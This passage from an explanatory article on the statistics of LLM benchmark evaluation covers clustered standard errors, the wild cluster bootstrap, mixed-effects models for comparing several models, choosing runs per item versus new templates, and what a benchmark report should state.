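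3. Recompute the estimate and its clustered standard error, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat, and compare the real ratio with the results.

For the gap between two models on the same items, the deviations under the null hypothesis are the score differences, so this method is the cluster sign-flip test with a standard error added. It needs the same symmetry and, at the 5% level, the same minimum of six clusters. Some software offers random multipliers with six possible values instead of two. With five clusters, that gives 7,776 possible redraws instead of 32. The extra redraws make the p-values finer but add no evidence.

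The wild cluster bootstrap is less dependable when the comparison is between different clusters, such as new templates and published ones. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that with a small, fixed number of clusters, its known guarantees require rather similar covariates in every cluster. In simulations for *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019), where some clusters were 20 times as noisy as others, it gave too many false positives as the number of noisy clusters grew. MacKinnon and colleagues find that it almost never detects a difference when one group has only a few clusters, so it would probably miss a difference between two new templates and 80 published ones.

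### Mixed-effects models for several LLMs

A leaderboard compares many models, and testing every pair separately produces false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared significantly different in 19% of simulations. Dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of pairs, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduced that rate to 4%.

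Mandujano Reyes proposes a single statistical model for all the scores:

score = overall mean + model effect + cluster effect + item effect + noise

The model effects are fixed, because readers care about those particular models. The cluster and item effects are random draws, which makes this a mixed-effects model. The item effect is needed because without it, differences in difficulty between items count as noise, as though each model had answered a different set of questions.

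The example compares six models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. With only a subject effect in the mixed model, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was 1.57 points. Adding an item effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level before correction. After Bonferroni correction, three of them remained significant in the paired tests but only two in the mixed model, where the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033.

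This version of the statistical model is not enough to support a claim about new clusters. It gives every AI model the same cluster and item effects, which cancel when two AI models are compared, so it treats the remaining differences as independent. Mandujano Reyes presents it as including Miller's clustered formula for two AI models, but that formula also allows one AI model to be better on particular clusters. Representing those strengths requires another random effect for each combination of AI model and cluster, written `(1 | cluster:model)` in the R software the paper uses. Without it, the analysis has the same weakness as flipping items separately.

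Mixed models also need enough clusters to estimate their variances. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* recommends small-sample corrections when there are fewer than 30 to 40 clusters. The Kenward-Roger and Satterthwaite corrections both adjust the degrees of freedom, and Kenward-Roger also adjusts the standard errors. Software may also estimate the between-cluster variance as exactly zero and then fit the model as if there were no clusters. This happened to Mandujano Reyes in an early simulation with weakly clustered data.

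### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Main assumption | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, G − 1 degrees of freedom | Cluster averages are roughly normal and clusters similar in size | Very wide intervals below about five clusters |
| Leave-one-cluster-out standard error (CV3) | Clusters are independent and none dominates | Still needs a t multiplier |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Symmetric deviations, or many clusters | Cannot reach 5% significance with fewer than six clusters if it uses only signs |
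| Mixed-effects model | The right random effects are in the model | Variance estimates are poor with few clusters |
| Bayesian clustered model | The prior for the correlation is reasonable | The prior may decide the answer |
| Outside pilot | The pilot has the same ICC as the evaluation | Failed for pass@16 |

For an average score on ten or more clusters of similar size, the t interval is a sensible default. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest comparing several methods and treating disagreement between them as a warning. With two or three clusters, a useful interval has to rely on a pilot study or a prior, because the evaluation itself contains almost no information about variation between clusters.

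### How many runs of each item

It is better to avoid the problem when planning the evaluation. Suppose the items are independent, each new item costs c, and each run costs r. With K runs per item, a budget of B pays for B/(c + Kr) items. Let b be the variance between items and w the variance between runs. The variance of the mean score is then:

(b + w/K) × (c + Kr)/B = (bc + wr + bKr + wc/K)/B

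Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. Their product is always bwcr, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best K = √(w/b × c/r)

If runs cost money but items are free, the formula gives K below 1, so one run per item is best. In the version of the constructed benchmark with 100 independent items, b and w are both 0.12, so if a new item costs as much as 100 runs, ten runs per item is best.

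Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule and apply it to their LeetCode problems, where w was about 0.28 times b. More than one run per problem is worthwhile when adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs are best when it takes as much as about 88. Five runs stay close to the best design even if the figure of 88 is wrong by a factor of ten. The interval would be only 1.3% wider than under the best design if a problem took ten times as much, and 9% wider if it took a tenth as much.

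Repeated runs could not have helped much on this benchmark. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem to measure both variances, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

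Sometimes no more items are available. Messing ran simulated evaluations on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions, 30 of which served as a pilot. The best plan used the other 170 questions first and then used the remaining calls on new prompt wordings. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it ran out of them.

Evaluators can also adapt the plan to the results so far. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a budget between tasks and repeats, and use disagreements between repeats to bound the error. They tested 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs for each configuration. Their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

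### New templates or new variants

Suppose the builders of the constructed benchmark can add 100 items. Adding ten variants to each existing template lowers the standard error from 9.7 to 9.6 points. Writing ten new templates with ten items each lowers it to 6.8. New templates also make the estimate of the standard error more precise, which lowers the t multiplier from 2.26 to 2.09. The margin of error is about 22 points with more variants and 14 with more templates.

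New templates usually cost more, so the best number of variants depends on the price. If a template costs C in addition to its items, the same reasoning gives:

best number of items per template = √((between-item variance)/(between-template variance) × C/c)

If a new template costs as much as 48 runs and a new item as much as 4, the best design for the constructed benchmark has two items per template and four runs per item. The original design costs as much as 2,480 runs, and the same money would buy 38 templates under the new design. The standard error would then fall to 5.6 points and the margin of error to about 11. If templates cost much more, the formula would give more items per template.

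To plan a comparison, Kotawala multiplies the number of independent items needed by the design effect of the paired differences. Suppose the two models still differ by 20 points in either direction depending on the template, but one is 5 points better on average. An evaluator would need about 750 independent items to detect this gap 80% of the time. With a design effect of 2.5, the number rises to about 1,880, or 188 templates of ten items each. The extra items have to come from new templates, because with only ten templates the standard error of the gap can never fall below 6.3 points.

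Qiu gives a similar example for GSM-Symbolic, in which a team with 100 problems wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 3.9 points with 50 templates and 6.4 with 20, so the team needs about 50 templates. However, choosing sources evenly can bias the score. When Qiu drew SWE-bench repositories with equal probability regardless of size, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the full-benchmark score. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the bias.

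### What to report

Readers can check an interval only if they know how the evaluator calculated it. A benchmark report should state:

- The population that the score is meant to describe, such as the same items, new items from the same templates, or new templates.
- The number of clusters, what they are, and the size of the largest.
- The number of runs per item, and any wording, judge or server that the runs shared.
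- The ICC, with the data it came from. For a comparison, this should be the ICC of the score differences.
- The unit that the analyst resampled or flipped, and the multiplier or correction for few clusters.
- Any prior or pilot that affected the width of the interval.

A few sentences are enough to report this for the constructed benchmark: "The model scored 60% on 100 items, ten from each of ten templates, with 16 independent runs per item under one wording. The ICC of item scores within templates, estimated from these data, was 0.71. The 95% interval for new templates of the same kind is 38% to 82%, based on the ten template averages and Student's t with 9 degrees of freedom."
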